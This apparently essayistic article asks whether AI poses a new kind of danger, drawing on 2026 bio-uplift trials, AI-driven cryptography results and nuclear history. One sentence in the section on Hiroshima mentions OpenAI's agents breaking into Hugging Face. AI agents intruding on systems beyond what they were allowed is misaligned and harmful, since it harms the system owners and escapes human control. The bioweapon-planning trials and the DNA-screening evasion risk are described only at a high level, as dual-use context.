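Anthropic has since tested people with more training. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes the company's earlier trials, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials showed notable uplift and were one reason the company put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

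In April 2026 Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points where a mistake would ruin the whole procedure. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 such mistakes on average, and their plans were significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. The model alone did about as well, averaging 4.0 across five attempts.

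Nobody produced a complete plan, and even the best one contained two mistakes that would have made it fail. The groups were also so small that chance could have considerably affected the results. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than people using the newer Opus 4.6, though they had four days instead of three to do the same 16 hours of work.

The crop disease exercises tested whether AI could substitute for rare expertise. Each team designed a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus, so the task was defensive. In June, Anthropic reported that two of the three generalist teams had beaten all three specialist teams. Generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if a team's background made no difference, so the result does not show that generalists are better. In September, Anthropic found the specialists slightly ahead,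 but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The two exercises suggest that specialist knowledge made little difference when every team had the model.

The exercises had no comparison group working without AI, so nobody knows how much AI helped. The graders of the first exercise estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams took 16 hours. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about 36 times as fast. In the second exercise, seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. These are opinions, but they come from people who knew how long such work usually takes.

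Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that neither Mythos 5 nor its successor, Mythos 5.1, could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. It also treats its recent models as able to help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, though it says it is not fully confident that they can.

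That is a judgement about what might happen. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) discusses how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk. There is a little evidence from actual use. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which Claude users were doing biological research that worried the company. The users were scientists, which is another reason not to take much comfort from a null result for novices.

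### Cheaper, or new?

In computing, it is easier to tell whether an AI system has made something newly possible or only made it less work, because anyone can check an answer. Two results from the autumn of 2026 show the difference.

RSA, a common form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a much larger number. Researchers test this difficulty by trying to factor published challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports two new records in September 2026. Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its coding agent, Devin, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude.

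The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. They did not invent a new way to factor numbers. By the usual formula for the best published method, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. A skilled team with enough computers could have done it earlier if it had thought it worth the effort, so the "nothing new" objection fits this case well.

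A cheaper attack can still expose a particular target, even if the method is old. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of chips could now break keys of that length. Anyone who still uses such a key has lost its protection. A 2,048-bit key, now the usual minimum, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the record, so no plausible fall in the price of computing would threaten it without a better method.

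The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely held belief about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every possibility takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Faster methods existed, but according to the hypothesis, the time would always grow exponentially with *n*.

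In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated method whose running time grows more slowly than that, which refuted the hypothesis. The method, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), came with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm without human input.

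LeCun's comparison with a library does not work here because no library contained the answer. People might have found it eventually, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. But until then, many results in the field had assumed that the hypothesis was true.

The new method is not a weapon, because an algorithm can be faster for enormous values of *n* and still be slower than older ones on every problem that anyone needs to solve. A practical method whose time grew only as a fixed power of *n* would break nearly all encryption, but whether one exists is part of the P versus NP question, which is still open. The refutation was entirely new but has threatened nobody so far, whereas the factoring records had practical consequences almost at once, even though they used an old method.

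### Flaws that had always existed

AI has since found dangerous weaknesses, unknown to the public, in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement about them with OpenAI on 5 December 2026. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so a sufficiently clever person could in principle have found them without AI. An intelligence agency may have done so and kept it secret.

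The companies say the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics chosen to withstand quantum computers. The companies had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but will do so in the first half of 2027.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish their methods. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, adds that they are restricting access to the research. *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause.

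The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, another Turing Award winner, argued against slowing down that week. She supported careful disclosure, but wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

The events support her view. Two companies had found weaknesses independently, and the same two had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month, so a third could probably do the same before long. Other laboratories also learned from the joint statement that weaknesses exist, that AI can find them, and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look, much as other countries learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked.

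Her argument is strongest where a replacement already exists, because finding a flaw early gives people time to switch. It would be weaker for research that revealed a new way to make a virus more dangerous, because people cannot replace the human immune system.

### When more of the same becomes something else

An increase in an existing capability can amount to a new kind of threat if far more people can attack, if attacks come faster than anyone can repair the damage, or if no defence works. No defence worked against atomic bombs once countries had enough of them.

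An estimated 30,000 people can create new pathogens. If AI multiplied that number by 1.4, the factor from the laboratory trial, there would be 42,000, which would make the threat worse but not new in kind. If a later model gave the same ability to one in a hundred of 100 million people with some scientific training, there would be a million more. The trials do not show that this has happened, and the largest effects they found were on tasks done on paper or at a computer. Small gains could also add up, because making a weapon takes many steps. If ten independent steps were each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, overall success would be 29 times as likely. But the steps are not independent when the same person does them all, and Hong and colleagues estimated that people were only about 1.3 times as likely to complete all three main tasks with AI.

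Speed is a more pressing concern in computer security. The number of known but unrepaired flaws is roughly the number found each month multiplied by the number of months a repair takes. If people find 10 a month and each takes three months to repair, about 30 are unrepaired at any time. If AI helps them find 100 a month and repairs still take three months, about 300 are unrepaired. To keep the number at 30, defenders would have to repair each flaw in about nine days.

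This is why it matters who gets a new model first. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz thought that releasing Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would have caused chaos, while the limited release gave software companies a head start on fixing flaws. A program also has a limited number of flaws, so defenders who use the same tools could eventually have few left to fix, as long as they don't add new ones just as quickly.

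Encryption is different, because installing a better standard does not protect messages that somebody has already copied. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it years later, once there is a way to break the encryption. Secrets that have to last therefore need the better standard before anyone can break the old one.

LeCun is optimistic about defence in general. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on the podcast where he gave his interview. By their summary, one of his premises is that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. Nimitz said much the same after Hiroshima, but there is still no defence against a large nuclear attack. The post-quantum standards support LeCun's view better, because cryptographers had them ready before anyone announced the flaws.

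Researchers still have no good measure of whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. The uplift trials mostly test the steps of an attack, and the crop disease exercises, which did test a defence, had no comparison group working without AI. AI has certainly helped defenders in biology. Chan and colleagues note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. But they also warn that DNA suppliers often screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, and AI can design sequences that work the same way but look different, which this screening could miss.

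Attackers and defenders in biology also have to do physical work, and defenders usually have more of it. An attacker needs to produce one virus that spreads by itself, while defenders have to identify the virus, develop and test a vaccine, and make and deliver billions of doses. AI has so far sped up vaccine design much more than the other steps.

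## What historians make of the comparison

Researchers who look to the history of the atomic bomb for lessons about AI mostly assume that AI will change the world. They ask how governments might control it, so they have more to say about how people respond to a new kind of danger than about whether AI is one.

### Forty-three studies

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works of this sort. She searched academic databases and the web for writing in English, and kept works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She left out works that did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations. The 43 deal with four problems:

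- how people tried to control nuclear technology in its first years
- how rival states handle arms races and deterrence
- whether nuclear treaties and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency are good models for AI
- how a country can make a technology safe at home, as regulators do with nuclear power stations

Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it supplies concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the theory of nuclear arms races with that of patent races and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging competitors to release immature systems sooner. The comparison also supplies warnings, since a policy that failed for nuclear weapons, or worked only because uranium is a physical material, may be a bad one to copy. Finally, it makes bold options easier to discuss,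 because governments have discussed them before.

Her rules for choosing works make this conclusion more likely, since someone who thought the comparison useless would probably not have studied a nuclear case and drawn recommendations from it. None of these uses depends on the bomb being unique. Navies raced to build battleships before 1914, so the theory of arms races could fit AI even if AI were no more like an atomic bomb than like a battleship.

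### An opening that lasted about a year

The boldest proposals for controlling atomic energy date from 1946. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the attempts between 1944 and 1951 to put it under international control. In March 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer drew up the proposal on which the Baruch Plan was based. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every atomic plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the group sincerely believed this could work, and that no other weapon of the 1940s attracted such proposals.

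Historians give two main reasons why governments took the idea seriously. The bomb was spectacular, and a terrible war had convinced many people that ordinary politics had failed.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it much harder for Moscow to accept. His version began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the United States could have learned what it wanted and withdrawn before giving up much. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of signing up, and that each country punish its own violators. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to end it.

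American support for an agreement had faded by then. In January Groves had told Congress that the country needed either an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" in them. The discovery of Soviet spies in February made the idea less popular, and Truman had lost interest by the middle of the year. In 1947 Oppenheimer himself asked the American negotiator to withdraw from the talks.

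Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that this is a single case, in which one different event might have changed the result, so they advise readers to learn from the many decisions along the way and not mainly from the outcome. This helps only somewhat, because a small circle of people made most of those decisions within a few years, and all of them were dealing with the same Soviet government. The records are also much better for the American side. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, but it is hard to be sure of this without knowing what Stalin might have accepted.

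Some of their lessons rest on very little evidence. They suggest that people who want ambitious agreements should look for officials about to leave office, because Stimson made his appeal just before retiring, and Secretary of State James Byrnes set up the committee behind the March proposal after he had lost influence. These are only two cases, and Stimson had wanted a new system of control since April 1945, months before he retired.

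### Secrecy, spies and a calculation about the air

Ord partly answers the problem of the single case by treating the wartime atomic weapons programmes of the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan as something of a natural experiment. But the five programmes were not independent. The British told the Americans that a uranium bomb would need fast neutrons, and Soviet spies reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium, which Soviet physicists had thought impossible.

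Ord draws his main lesson for AI from the spies at Los Alamos. Some people have suggested that developers could make AI more powerful first and leave the safety work until just before it reached general intelligence. Ord estimates that even with security as good as Los Alamos had, key ideas would reach rivals within about two months to two years, leaving almost no time for that work.

His own history suggests that a country can keep its lead after its secrets leak. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the Nagasaki design in October 1945, but the first Soviet test came almost four years later, because the Soviets still had to find uranium and build the plants. With AI, a lot would depend on what leaked, since a finished model is much easier to use than a training method.

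Secrecy also revealed information to the Soviets. They guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started to disappear from the journals. Later, a sentence in the first version of the Smyth Report mentioned a problem that could stall a reactor. Officials cut that sentence from the second version, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions sentence by sentence realised that it was important.

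Secrecy also kept Americans from knowing how many bombs their own country had. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a war plan of January 1946 that called for 98 atomic bombs on 17 Soviet cities, with another 98 in reserve, when the United States had fewer than ten. If staff officers did not know how many bombs existed, outsiders such as Brodie and Blackett could only guess. Much of the early argument over whether the bomb had changed war depended on that number.

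In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed openness among the differences between AI and early nuclear technology. That difference has since shrunk. OpenAI and Anthropic found the cryptographic flaws of 2026 with unreleased models, so outsiders must again debate a technology whose most advanced examples they cannot examine.

One of Ord's cases concerns scientific error rather than rivalry. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in the air or the sea, which would spread around the world. He and his colleagues calculated that this could not happen, but wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking their work. In 1954, scientists at Los Alamos badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb because they assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. Ord takes this as a reason not to be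 too confident in the earlier calculation.

The two calculations differed, since one had to predict a yield and the other only had to show that a reaction would die out. Still, this danger could have arisen from a test alone, before any government had decided to use the weapon. It is probably the closest parallel in the history of the bomb to the fear that people might lose control of an AI system while developing it.

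### Szilard's foresight

Szilard is a popular example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published a study by Katja Grace that checked this story. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her main conclusions, with a warning that nobody had vetted them separately.

Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible and could make a bomb thousands of times as powerful as existing ones. But his 1934 patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted Roosevelt, who set up a committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later rush to build a bomb. Szilard had more success persuading physicists not to publish sensitive results, until Joliot-Curie refused. Grace concluded that these efforts probably slowed the German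 project, though this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

Wellerstein was harsher in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, conducted in April 2014, where he called Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". The patent assumed a kind of nuclear reaction that nobody had observed, and Szilard was not thinking of fission. He wanted to begin his search with iridium, 15 places from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein saw no good reason for anyone in 1934 to think the idea workable, and said that the patent looks visionary only to people who ignore everything wrong in it.

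Szilard's example is weak evidence that early warnings about AI are likely to be right. People remember him because fission turned out to exist. A fair test would also count the scientists who warned about inventions that never worked.

Even the effect of Szilard's secrecy campaign is uncertain. Fermi agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite, which can slow the neutrons in a reactor. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans do not appear to have noticed.

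Ord and Wellerstein also differ on how much one person can do. Ord thinks some individuals may have changed the date of a working bomb by a year or more, while Wellerstein says that academic historians put more weight on institutions. Both describe how a British report concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical, and how an American official filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out what had happened, and the American effort soon sped up. The story gives some support to both views, because Oliphant clearly mattered but was passing on a committee's findings.

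### Choosing another comparison

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University think the comparison does more harm than good. Their 2025 article in a Peking University journal, *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly "Getting past the trap of nuclear analogy"), describes two mistakes.

AI and nuclear technology each stood out from the other technologies of their time, but that does not mean they resemble each other. This is a good argument against borrowing nuclear remedies for AI. It does not affect the claim that a difference in degree can become a difference in kind, because the bomb is only an example of that claim.

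The other mistake is to treat America's relationship with China like its relationship with the Soviet Union. The American and Chinese economies depend on each other, and many other countries and companies influence what happens to AI. Su and Jia also accuse American hawks of deliberately using the comparison to win support for a tougher policy towards China.

Su and Jia would rather explain AI to the public with comparisons that do not cause panic, such as the internet, electricity or the steam engine. But choosing a comparison because it calms people is open to the same objection as choosing one because it alarms them. They partly anticipate this by saying that using several comparisons shows that no single one fits.

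They also argue that regulators know what the danger of nuclear technology is but not where it is, whereas nobody can say in advance what the danger of AI will be. This contrast is too sharp, because people learned about some of the worst effects of nuclear weapons late. Those who argued in the 1940s about whether the bomb was new did not know about nuclear winter, which may be its deadliest effect. Scientists did not work out until the early 1980s that soot from burning cities might block the sun and ruin harvests around the world.

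*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI than a nuclear attack. It says that people who equate AI with the sudden destruction of an attack are using a picture from the early Cold War. AI already spreads disinformation and erodes people's shared sense of reality, and the essay predicts more disruption of this kind, with uncertain effects that set off others. Nuclear winter is a good comparison for harm that spreads through connected systems. However, the harms in the essay have no obvious starting point, whereas a nuclear winter would begin with a nuclear war, which everyone would notice.

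Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, gives this difference more weight in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He finds "partial utility" in the nuclear comparison, but doubts that governments would know when a rival had built superintelligence. Even after radioactive debris had revealed the first Soviet atomic test, some senior American officials did not believe their monopoly was over. A new AI system would leave no such trace, and Rehman thinks people might take a long time to agree that anyone had built a superintelligence.

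In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, an essay published by RWTH Aachen University, Röhrlich questions a common reason for rejecting the comparison. Critics such as Klyman and Piliero say that peaceful nuclear work is easier to separate from weapons work than peaceful AI is from harmful AI. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, answers that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where to draw the line between peaceful and weapons work. Governments drew it by negotiation and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof.

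### Did Hiroshima produce agreement?

Several works Hatz reviewed contrast the lack of agreement about AI with what she calls the "unified response" to Hiroshima. Su and Jia make a similar point about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which pushed governments towards controlling nuclear risks. They are right that AI has had no such crisis. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

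The claim about 1945 is much weaker. Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders that they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures thought they could not stop it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency did not exist until 1957. The evidence Zaidi and Dafoe collected shows how divided opinion was, even within the United States and Britain.

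| Who | What they thought |
|---|---|
| US Army | The bomb could help slow Soviet armies, but would not transform war |
| US Navy | It would be central to stopping a Soviet attack |
| US Air Force | It could land a knockout blow, a view the service reached only gradually |
| Churchill, then out of office | It could keep the Soviet Union in check |
| Many atomic scientists | It made international control essential |
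| American public, September 1945 | About 70 percent opposed sharing the secret, and 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long |
| American public, October 1945 | 67 percent wanted the powers to agree never to use the bomb, and 17 percent wanted control through the UN Security Council |

If the September figures come from similar groups of people, at least 60 percent of Americans opposed sharing a secret they expected to lose anyway.

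People agreed more about the danger itself. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, people widely believed in late 1945 and 1946 that the next major war would wipe out cities and kill millions. Wellerstein told Grace that the idea of international control was "very common, even among military men" just after the war. For a few months, many people seem to have agreed that the world needed some way to control the bomb, but they did not agree on what form the control should take or on how far the bomb had changed war.

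Some of the best warnings also came before Hiroshima. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, suggested international inspections in September 1944, and the Franck Report warned of an arms race two months before the bombing. Gordin thinks the bomb owed its special standing largely to the way the war ended, and historians like him would add that the surrender shaped how people interpreted Hiroshima.

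The bombing of Hiroshima also encouraged rivals by proving that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. A month before the attack, Teller had suggested that using the bomb might show people how terrible it was and make a nuclear peace more likely, while most of the atomic scientists feared that its use would set a precedent for using it again. Ord presumes that both effects are real but does not know which is stronger.

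Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, explain differently what made agreement possible. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Governments signed it in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. If they are right, an AI disaster would not be enough to produce a treaty. It might even speed up the race, because if it showed how powerful AI had become, some governments would want to restrict AI and others would want to have it first.

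The lack of an AI Hiroshima probably matters more as a gap in the evidence. In the autumn of 1945, investigators in Hiroshima and Nagasaki could measure how far from the explosions brick walls had failed and estimate how many people had died at each distance. De Seversky, Brodie and Blackett could all use evidence of the bomb's effects, even though they disagreed about its significance. Nobody has similar measurements for the disasters people fear most from AI.
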